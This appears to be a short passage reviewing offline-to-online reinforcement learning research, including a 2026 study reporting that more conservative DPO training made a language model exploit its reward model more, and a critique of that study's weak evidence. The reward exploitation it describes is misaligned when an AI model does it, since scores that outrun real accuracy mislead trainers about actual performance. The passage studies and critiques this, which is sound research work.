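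No single approach seems to suit every case. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) argues that online training should preserve the pretrained policy or the offline dataset, whichever is stronger, while still allowing the policy to learn. The paper's predictions strongly agreed with the results in 45 of 63 cases and were opposite to them in three.

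Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative offline training made a language model exploit its reward model more during later online training. They trained three versions with DPO at increasing values of β, the strength of the pull toward the starting model. They then summed, over training, how far the reward model's score exceeded accuracy on math problems. The totals rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

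This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty during online training also increased with β, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of offline pessimism. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes answers less varied, but the measured variety of word choices was almost the same in all three versions before online training and rose slightly in the most conservative one afterward. A better test would repeat each run several times and use the same online penalty for all three versions.
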